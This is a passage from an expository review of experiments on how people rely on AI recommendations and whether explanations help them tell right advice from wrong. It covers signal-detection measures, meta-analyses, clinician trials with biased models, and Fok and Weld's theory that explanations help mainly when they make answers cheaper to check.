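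where the likelihood ratio covers everything the person has noticed about the case, and *k* is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one. With a 70% accurate AI and equally bad errors, the threshold is 0.43. The person should accept unless the evidence is more than 2.3 times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is five times worse, the threshold rises to 2.14, and the person needs positive evidence that the AI is right.

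The paper defines "over-reliance" as using a criterion for accepting advice that is too lenient for the stakes, so accepting a wrong recommendation is not necessarily over-reliance. A surveyor who accepts a few wrong identifications in a routine count may be relying on the AI sensibly, while a doctor with the same acceptance rates may be relying on it too much.

A study needs enough wrong recommendations to estimate sensitivity. If it includes only four and a participant accepts them all, *F* is 1 and *z*(*F*) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which makes *F* 4.5/5, or 0.90. This estimate is usable but is based on only four answers, so it is better to pool several sets of cases.

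### Cases where the person and the AI disagree

An expert on warblers can achieve high sensitivity without reading any explanations, by identifying each bird and accepting the AI's answer only when it matches their own. Sensitivity measured over all cases therefore combines knowledge of birds with skill at judging advice. To separate these, researchers often ask people to answer before they see the AI's answer, then look at what they do when the two answers differ.

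Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this two-step procedure. Ten reported *relative AI reliance*, which measures how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct answer. Nine reported *relative self-reliance*, which measures how often people who start with the correct answer keep it when the AI is wrong. In a two-option task, these measures equal *H* and 1 − *F* for the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

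Older measures can misdescribe the same behaviour. If a surveyor and the AI both answer "willow warbler" and the bird is a chiffchaff, the usual measure counts this as over-reliance, even if the surveyor ignored the AI. Thirteen of the studies reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, but neither figure means much without the other. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure accounts for whether the AI was right. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision.

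Schoeffer and colleagues object to the two-step procedure because many real decisions involve no separate first answer, and because people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Its results may therefore understate how readily people accept advice that appears on the screen from the start.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to disagreements between people and AI in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43, which means people distinguished right from wrong advice poorly, and a criterion of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to take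 any advice.

The AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements, while people ended up with the right answer in about 52%. They would have done better by switching to the AI's answer every time, so even an explanation that only persuaded could have raised their accuracy. But on one set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's criterion was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination could have improved their decisions much.

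Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 experimental conditions with more than 50,000 further decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or criterion. Across these tasks, explanations did not consistently increase discrimination or acceptance.

### Grading the outcome or the strategy

*H* and *F* both depend on whether each recommendation turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call reliance judged in this way *outcome-graded*. They prefer a definition based on what could be expected beforehand, which they call *strategy-graded*.

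Random outcomes limit the sensitivity that anyone can achieve. If all the AI's errors were like the one in the earlier example of two identical loan applications, even a perfect judge of the available evidence would have a sensitivity of zero. A low score may therefore be due to the task rather than to careless people or a bad explanation.

Strategy grading requires an estimate of how well the AI and the person will do, and the estimate depends on what the person knows. Fok and Weld distinguish several possibilities:

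- With only the two track records, the best policy is to follow whichever party is usually more accurate. This can never produce complementary performance.
- With details of the case as well, a person can make exceptions. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it tends to fail.
- With the recommendation itself, a person can treat different answers differently. If an AI rarely gives false positives, its positive results need little scrutiny and its negative ones need more.
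- An explanation may add something further, but Fok and Weld argue that it rarely does unless it helps the person check the answer, a theory that "Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check" takes up.

This definition fits decisions under uncertainty better, but it is harder to apply. Researchers can count wrong recommendations once they know the answers, but they can only estimate the expected accuracy of a person and an AI on a particular case. People can also misjudge their own ability and follow a poor strategy in good faith.

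By either standard, good reliance is worth less when there are many possible answers. Avery and Blake, the two image sorters, have 1,000 categories to choose from, so rejecting a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one. The formula for two options needs another term, *s*, for the person's accuracy after rejecting a wrong recommendation:

accuracy = *aH* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*)*s*

For both people, *H* is 1 and *F* is practically 0. They differ only in *s*, which is 0.8 for Avery and 0.5 for Blake, and this is why their final accuracies are 82% and 55%. An explanation that further improved Blake's sensitivity would not help Blake, who needs support with sorting images.

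### Comparing people with an ideal reasoner

Guo and colleagues estimate how much an explanation could help by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who knows how all the available information relates to the truth. Their *rational benchmark* is this reasoner's expected score after seeing the case. In the invented example with a 70% accurate AI, a reasoner who knew only the AI's record would accept all its advice and score 70%. Comparing only the two groups of people would show a gain from 67.5% to 69%. The benchmark shows that both groups did worse than someone who used no explanation at all.

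The result that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner is Proposition 1 in the paper. In the notation used earlier for the value of information, it says

*R*(case, prediction, explanation) = *R*(case, prediction)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can derive one piece of information from another without knowing the true state, the derived information cannot support better decisions than the original. When a system computes its explanation from the case and the prediction, an ideal reasoner who has both could compute the explanation too, so it cannot improve that reasoner's decisions. By the same argument, the prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs.

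An explanation can inform people even when it would give an ideal reasoner no new information. Suppose an AI states that 8,051 is not a prime number and adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. An ideal reasoner would already know this from the number alone. Most people would not, but they can confirm it in a minute.

Guo and colleagues describe ways people fall short of the ideal reasoner. A *misinformed* person gets a blurred version of the evidence, like a surveyor who overlooks the bird's legs, and an explanation may draw attention to what they missed. A *misoptimising* person has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps because they are tired or short of time. An explanation may help them estimate whether the AI is right and use its answer accordingly. An *uninformed* person knows nothing about how the evidence or the AI's predictions relate to the truth, so only an explanation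 that directly conveys something about the truth can help, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

The proposition does not cover explanations that contain information from outside the case either. If the AI supports its answer, "chiffchaff," with a recording of the song made at the same spot that morning, even an ideal reasoner who has studied every pixel of the photograph learns something new.

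To apply the scheme, Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- The theoretical value is *R*(case) − *R*(∅), the most that anyone could gain by using all the information in the case. It is the same for every explanation, and if it is small, no explanation of the case can help much.
- The human-complementary value is *R*(case) − *R*(human decision), where the human decision is the one people make without the explanation. It measures the useful information that their decisions do not already reflect.
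- The behavioural value is the difference in average score between people who see the explanation and people who do not.

An experiment normally measures only the behavioural value. The other two values help explain a disappointing result. An explanation may fail because the case contains little more useful information, because people already use that information, or because they ignore the information they weren't already using.

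The paper's medical demonstration uses chest X-rays and assumes that doing nothing scores 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available without looking at the X-ray, so there was room for improvement. But LIME, SHAP and similar cases added little useful information to the human decisions. Those decisions were simulated by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, and the demonstration did not test whether the explanations would have changed what doctors did.

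In another demonstration, the task was to determine whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed features picked out by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding recognisable patterns in a model's internal activity. Three features contained nearly all the useful information. With five features, accuracy rose by four percentage points but remained well below the benchmark. Again no people took part, and another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for them.

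Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments with human participants. In one, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. Four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Nearly all of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already contained, so the experimenters could have predicted that the explanations would help little by first testing a few participants without them.

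In the other experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most affected the AI's prediction raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 10.

Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so they most likely raised accuracy by making people readier to follow the AI. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right 51% of the time. Under the formula for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.74 points of accuracy with such an AI. Accepting its recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often would be enough to produce the whole seven-point gain. The real highlights did only three points better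 than the random ones, and the confidence intervals overlap, so most of their apparent benefit may also have come from persuasion.

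## Experiments in which an AI justifies its own recommendation

When an AI explains its recommendation, it nearly always gives a *one-sided explanation*, which supports only its own answer. For example, "the legs are dark" supports only the answer "chiffchaff". Early experiments seemed to show that these explanations help people decide. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and about 75% with the AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%.

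Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in every earlier experiment they tabulated, people did better with an explained AI than without it, but would have done better still by leaving the decision to the AI. An explanation that made people accept all of the AI's advice would therefore have raised their scores in every experiment, so the results could not show whether explanations help people notice an AI's errors.

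### An AI about as accurate as the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Some crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants in the review tasks earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

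For each task, one group saw only the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the one-sided explanation used LIME to highlight the words that contributed most to the AI's answer. No automated method could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions at the time, so one of the researchers wrote them. For correct answers, the researcher condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book. For wrong answers, the researcher made up supporting arguments of similar tone and length, so that they were as polished as the explanations for correct answers.

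When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were more accurate on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people with this help scored 89%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. With one-sided explanations, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People became more likely to accept the AI's answer in both cases, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in these averages.

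The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified one, people who saw one-sided explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because most people could classify those reviews correctly on their own. Participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make several obvious mistakes. They also reported ignoring it more often than participants in the other tasks. A persuasive explanation may therefore do less harm when people can easily see that the answer is wrong.

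### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks and scales, researchers first convert each result to a standardised difference:

*g* = (average score in one group − average score in the other) / standard deviation of individual scores

If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points and a *g* of 0.1 means a difference of one. Published meta-analyses compare people who have an AI's help with three baselines, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which one they use.

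| Comparison | Source | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with explained AI advice, against person alone | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Person with explained AI advice, against person with unexplained AI advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person and AI together, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same comparison, updated | *AutoAnalysis* | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

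The first two figures come from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pools 33 studies of classification tasks. Explained advice clearly helps people more than no advice, but most of that benefit comes from the advice, and the explanation adds about a sixth as much. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered only nine articles, similarly found that explained AI advice improved people's performance, but no more than AI predictions without explanations did.

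The benefit of an AI's advice can easily be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation that comes with it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants using a standard clinical rule detected only 10% of the patients who had strep throat. With an AI's advice, they detected about 60%. The rate was nearly the same in all three groups that received advice (62%, 60% and 62%), although two groups saw explanations of each case and the other saw only information about the AI's general performance.

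Even the small benefit of explanations in Haag's analysis may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting. In low-risk studies, adding an explanation had an effect of only 0.05, which could be due to chance. The effect was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four studies were high-risk, but without them the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

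The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag acknowledges that only some studies in the "unexplained" group displayed the AI's confidence, so the baseline was not uniform. Haag also could not test whether the effect depended on how accurate the AI's predictions were. This gap is important because when the AI is usually right, people score higher just by accepting its advice more readily.

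The third baseline in the table is the strictest, because it tests for complementary performance. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, with or without explanations. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when people were more accurate than the AI, but reduced performance when the AI was more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds two qualifications from the same analysis. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

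Despite that second qualification, newer systems do not seem to have solved the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents search for new studies and update the results, puts the average loss at 0.35, somewhat larger than before.

### Making the explanation more persuasive

Most of the explanations in these meta-analyses were highlights, charts or examples. Language models can instead write an argument, and a developer can choose how forceful it is. Marusich and colleagues tested whether the force of the argument matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a short table of facts about each person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases.

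For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Each participant decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was correct.

The neutral explanations raised reliance most clearly, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. The somewhat persuasive ones had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, and reliance tapered off with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but only 80 people read each type of explanation, so the experiment could not have detected an effect as small as the 0.09 in Haag's analysis.

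A further analysis suggests why more reliance did not bring more accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who also saw an explanation followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. In the two groups with persuasive explanations, 18 and 19 people out of 80 outscored the AI, compared with 24 who saw no explanation and 25 who saw a neutral one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that persuasive explanations helped people correct the AI.

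The result is more worrying because participants had a chance to learn how far to trust the AI's reasons. They found out 20 times whether the prediction they had just accepted or rejected was correct. A loan officer may wait years for comparable feedback, and a surveyor who never hears the birds sing gets no such feedback.

### Two experiments on car prices

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 participants no feedback. The participants judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. About half also saw a SHAP chart of the features behind each recommendation. Over twelve cars, the average participant switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times.

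People who found the AI more transparent made more switches, both helpful and harmful. Matschak and colleagues attribute the harmful switches to these people also believing that the AI was competent and that it shared responsibility for the outcome. When they controlled for these beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong answers. Understanding the AI may therefore protect people from its errors, while the trust that comes with understanding makes them more likely to accept those errors.

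The evidence for this account is indirect. Participants rated the AI's transparency and competence after they had finished, so people who had followed it often may have rated it higher to match their own behaviour. The direct correlation between seeing the charts and adopting wrong answers was only 0.105, which is too small to rule out chance in a sample of 200.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a more capable AI on a similar task. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its technical specifications alone and from both together. The combined assessment was the AI's overall advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right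 for 75% of them.

Every participant saw the overall advice. Some also saw the separate assessments, and some saw a written explanation with each assessment they received. The four resulting groups had 60 people each.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
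| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points when people saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which in a task with two options is the same as deciding correctly. By this definition, explanations improved appropriate reliance by a statistically significant amount in the one-sided test the researchers planned in advance.

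But people showed little sign of having become better at telling right advice from wrong. In both comparisons, people who saw explanations accepted about four more recommendations in every 100. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accepting four more at random would raise accuracy by two percentage points. That accounts for nearly all of the first gain and about half of the second. The rest could reflect slightly better judgement, but the researchers found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice.

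All four groups also did worse than the AI, which scored 75%. These participants were too reluctant to accept its advice, so an explanation that only persuaded them to follow it still improved their decisions.

The separate assessments had a similar effect. Seeing that the photographs and the specifications led to the same conclusion made people more willing to accept the overall advice, but seeing that they conflicted did not change people's decisions. The researchers had chosen listings so that the AI was right equally often in both situations, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct. In other systems it may be, and people would then be right to find it reassuring. Even so, it is concerning that people responded to agreement but not to conflict.

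### An experiment in which explanations exposed errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, obtained a much better result. They gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions with recommendations from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group of 20 students saw only the recommendations. Each of the other three groups of 20 also saw either an explanation by the model, an explanation that Bansal and colleagues had written, or the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

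| Support | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more right recommendations and also corrected more wrong ones. Persuasion alone can't explain both results, because it would have led students to correct fewer wrong recommendations. These students were significantly more accurate than every other group, and more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. No group answered the questions without an AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have outperformed unaided students.

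The correction rates are based on small numbers. Each group saw 80 wrong recommendations, four per student. Students given the language model's explanations corrected 38, still fewer than half, and those given only the recommendation corrected 22. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for the differences in correction and in accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

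The same paper includes an experiment in which explanations did not help. In it, 100 students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Those who received recommendations from an AI that was right on 60% of the puzzles scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and none of the additional information given with the recommendations made a significant difference. Students given explanations by a language model corrected 16.2% of the wrong recommendations, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences in correction rates between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

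In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered first without help, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

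Differences between the experiments could account for the contrasting results. Cohen and colleagues point out that LSAT questions and their explanations are both in words, so a reader can compare an explanation directly with the argument in the question. A student reading a verbal explanation of a puzzle has to translate it back into shapes and positions. The experiments also used different AI models, whose explanations may have differed in quality.

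The tasks also differed in how easily people could correct an error they suspected. A student had to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. The LSAT questions had four options, while the puzzles had eight, and students working alone solved only about a quarter of the puzzles. So even a student who correctly distrusted the AI's answer to a puzzle would often have chosen another wrong one. Blake, the image sorter, had the same problem.

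The paper's appendix shows that the prompts also differed, and this may be the most important difference. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the language model to explain the choice it considered best. For the LSAT questions, they asked it to briefly explain every option and how it related to the question, and they showed students the output unedited. The LSAT explanations were therefore not purely one-sided. A student could compare the model's explanation of the recommended answer with its explanations of the alternatives, and might notice that an alternative fitted the question better.

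The expert explanations are consistent with this interpretation. Like the language model's explanations, they were written in words and covered the same domain, but they argued for a single answer. Students who read them did much worse than students who read the language model's explanations. The two kinds of explanation also had different authors and may have differed in quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of arguing for one answer. To do that, researchers would need to give people explanations by the same model on the same questions, covering either every option or only the recommended one. Until then, the LSAT result is good evidence that some explanations can expose errors, but weak evidence that one-sided explanations do.

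### Clinicians with a biased AI

Students and crowd workers may lack the knowledge to judge an explanation. In a randomised trial published in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether professionals do better. Malcom and Smith describe the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the University of Michigan. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each viewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and 226 received explanations along with the AI's predictions.

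The clinicians had to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. When the predictions came with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used, the gain was 4.4 points, or 1.5 more than with predictions alone.

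The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from models deliberately trained to be biased. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps should have been a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density common in very old patients. But clinicians who saw the heat maps did not regain the lost accuracy.

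These explanations accurately showed that the AI was using the wrong part of the image, and a clinician who understood this would have had a good reason to reject its prediction. But to understand it, the clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density is a poor indicator of pneumonia, and conclude that the AI was using it as a sign of age. Jabbour notes that clinicians need to understand what an explanation is communicating before it can help them.

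The result also shows that professional knowledge does not always protect users from bad AI advice. These clinicians were qualified to diagnose the patients and did so fairly well alone, but they became much less accurate with a biased AI. A clinician can know how to diagnose pneumonia without knowing how an image classifier can go wrong. However, the trial used written cases, and clinicians at a bedside could examine the patient or order another test.

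### Wrong reasons for right answers

In the clinicians' trial, an accurate explanation could accompany bad advice. An AI can also reach the right answer but give a false reason. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 136 people identified birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. The correctness of the explanation and the participant's knowledge of birds both influenced how people relied on the AI and how well they did with it.

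In the later architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, described earlier for its effects on learning, incorrect explanations also had an immediate effect. The AI always named the correct style, so anyone who departed from its answer made a mistake. People made nearly twice as many mistakes with incorrect explanations as with correct ones.

This gap shows that people paid some attention to the content of the explanations. Some evidently noticed that a reason was poor and rejected the answer it came with. But when the reasons were wrong, people still gave the right answer in 86% of cases, almost as often as when they saw no reasons, so a false explanation deterred them only slightly. That did little harm here because every answer they were shown was correct. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether people would have been more suspicious of a false reason for a wrong answer.

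An answer can be worth accepting even when the AI gives a bad reason for it. Suppose a surveyor uses an AI to decide whether a photographed bird is a chiffchaff or a willow warbler, and the AI is right 70% of the time. If it gives a flawed reason with 30% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, an answer with a flawed reason still has a 64% chance of being right, and the surveyor should accept it unless the photograph suggests otherwise. If it gives a flawed reason with only 10% of its right answers but still 40% of its wrong ones, that chance falls to 37%, and the surveyor should choose the other species. The surveyor would need to test the AI on birds whose species are already known to find out which case applies.

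## Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

How often the AI gives flawed reasons for right answers would matter much less if the surveyor could check the identification itself. Fok and Weld's theory is that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. If they can't verify it, they can either accept the advice unchecked or solve the case alone, and neither produces complementary performance.

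The theory is consistent with older research on groups of people. Fok and Weld cite work by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis on mathematical problems, in which a group needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. The others had to know enough to recognise the solution, even if they could not have found it themselves. Answers to questions of taste or judgement cannot be demonstrated in this way, so a group can only try to reach agreement.

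### A path through a maze

In Fok and Weld's main example, a person has to decide whether a maze has an open route from its entrance to its exit, and an AI answers yes or no. If the AI gives only its answer, the person can't check it without solving the maze. If the AI answers yes and draws the route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall.

This kind of checking can make a person and an AI more accurate together than either is alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person, as it was for Avery, the image sorter.

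Fok and Weld compare this with *NP-complete* problems, a family of computer science problems that are hard to solve but quick to check. One is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, a number with 48 digits, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. But anyone can check a finished colouring, called a *certificate*, by looking at each link once. Mazes are much easier than this for a computer, so the comparison is about human effort. A person may have to explore many dead ends to find a route, but can check one by following a single line.

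In the yes-or-no version of the maze task, an open route proves that the answer is yes, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the answer is no, because another route may exist. If the AI answers no, it has no route to draw, so the person has to search the maze or trust the AI. Certificates have the same limit, because a faulty colouring does not prove that three colours are too few.

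A partial explanation may still help. Fok and Weld expect that a line showing 90% of the route would improve decisions, because the person would only have to find the rest.

Fok and Weld expect that a route to the recommended exit would hardly help if the maze had three exits and the question were which one is nearest, because the person would still not know how far away the others are. Showing the shortest routes to all three exits should help, because the person could compare their lengths. Fok and Weld did not test these predictions. Three routes would settle the question in a maze without loops, where only one route leads to each exit and an open route is therefore the shortest. But if the maze has loops, someone who sees routes of 40, 52 and 61 steps can confirm that all three are open without being able to rule out a 35-step shortcut to one of the exits that weren't recommended.

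The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits the prediction. Students did much better with explanations that covered every option than with arguments for only one, although the two kinds of explanation also had different authors.

### Twenty-nine earlier results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. For each one, they mark whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI achieved complementary performance.

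| Enabled verification | Complementary performance | Results | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting reoffending, income or loan defaults; spotting fake reviews |
| No | Unclear | 3 | The reviews and LSAT questions of Bansal and colleagues; classifying images with the help of similar cases |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes; quiz questions; questions answered from Wikipedia; two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations |

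Fok and Weld call three results unclear because people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

None of the results contradicts the theory. Five results picked at random from the 26 clear ones would have had a 1 in 65,780 chance of being exactly the five successes. But this calculation is meaningful only if Fok and Weld judged which explanations enabled verification without regard to how the experiments turned out. They define verification but describe no procedure for applying the definition, such as using raters who did not know the results or measuring how long checking took.

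Some of their judgements are hard to reproduce. They judge that written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents did not enable verification in an experiment by Parrish and colleagues, but that interactive rationales for similar questions did in an experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Only the second experiment produced complementary performance. Being able to ask follow-up questions may well make an answer easier to check, but knowing that an experiment succeeded could also make its explanations look more checkable.

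The failures and successes also differ in other ways. Many of the 21 failures concern outcomes that nobody can predict reliably, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In some, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so it made few errors for them to correct. A fairer test would first measure how quickly and accurately one group of people can judge the AI's answers with and without the explanation. It would then check whether those measurements predict how much the explanation helps another group.

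### Whether people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, came closer to such a test by controlling how much effort checking took. They point out that people who can check an answer may still choose not to. In their model, taken from behavioural economics, a person can solve the case alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. The person weighs the likely benefit of each strategy against the effort it takes, usually without being aware of it.

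The researchers describe the model in words, but a simple version is

value of a strategy = chance of a correct decision × reward − effort

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a careful check would raise the person's accuracy to 95%. If a correct decision earns 50 cents, checking adds 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 cents on average, which may be worth a little effort. If it earns one cent, checking adds only 0.15 cents, and few people would bother. An explanation can lead people to check by reducing the effort it takes.

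Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much work as solving the case. For example, an AI might explain its calorie estimate for a photographed meal by listing the ingredients. To check the estimate, the person has to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is no easier than judging the meal directly.

The researchers tested the model in five studies with 731 crowd workers. Each maze had four marked exits, and participants had to find the one that connected to the start. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). The researchers simulated an AI that chose the correct exit in 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people scored in pilot tests. In most of the studies, participants practised alone and then with the AI, learning each time whether they were right. Participants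 got no feedback during the main task. Someone guessing at random would have an over-reliance rate of 25%.

Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI chose the wrong exit, its route went through a wall.

The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical models of how much each change reduced over-reliance. An interval that excludes zero indicates a reliable difference, but the estimates are not in percentage points.

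| Comparison | Mazes | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route, against answer only | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route, against written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, against 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

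When people saw only the AI's answer, they over-relied on it more for medium mazes than for easy ones. Highlighted routes clearly reduced over-reliance for hard mazes, where they saved the most work. The researchers had also predicted a reduction for medium mazes, but found only weak evidence of one.

An exploratory analysis found that highlighted routes improved accuracy on hard mazes too, so people were not rejecting more of the AI's answers indiscriminately. Fok and Weld count the maze study among their five successes. However, the exploratory analysis compared people who saw the route with people who saw only the answer, not with people working alone.

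The comparison with written directions is the best evidence for the theory, because the directions described the same kind of route as the highlighted line and differed mainly in how much work they took to check. In a further exploratory analysis, people who saw written directions over-relied about as much as people who saw no explanation, whatever the size of the maze.

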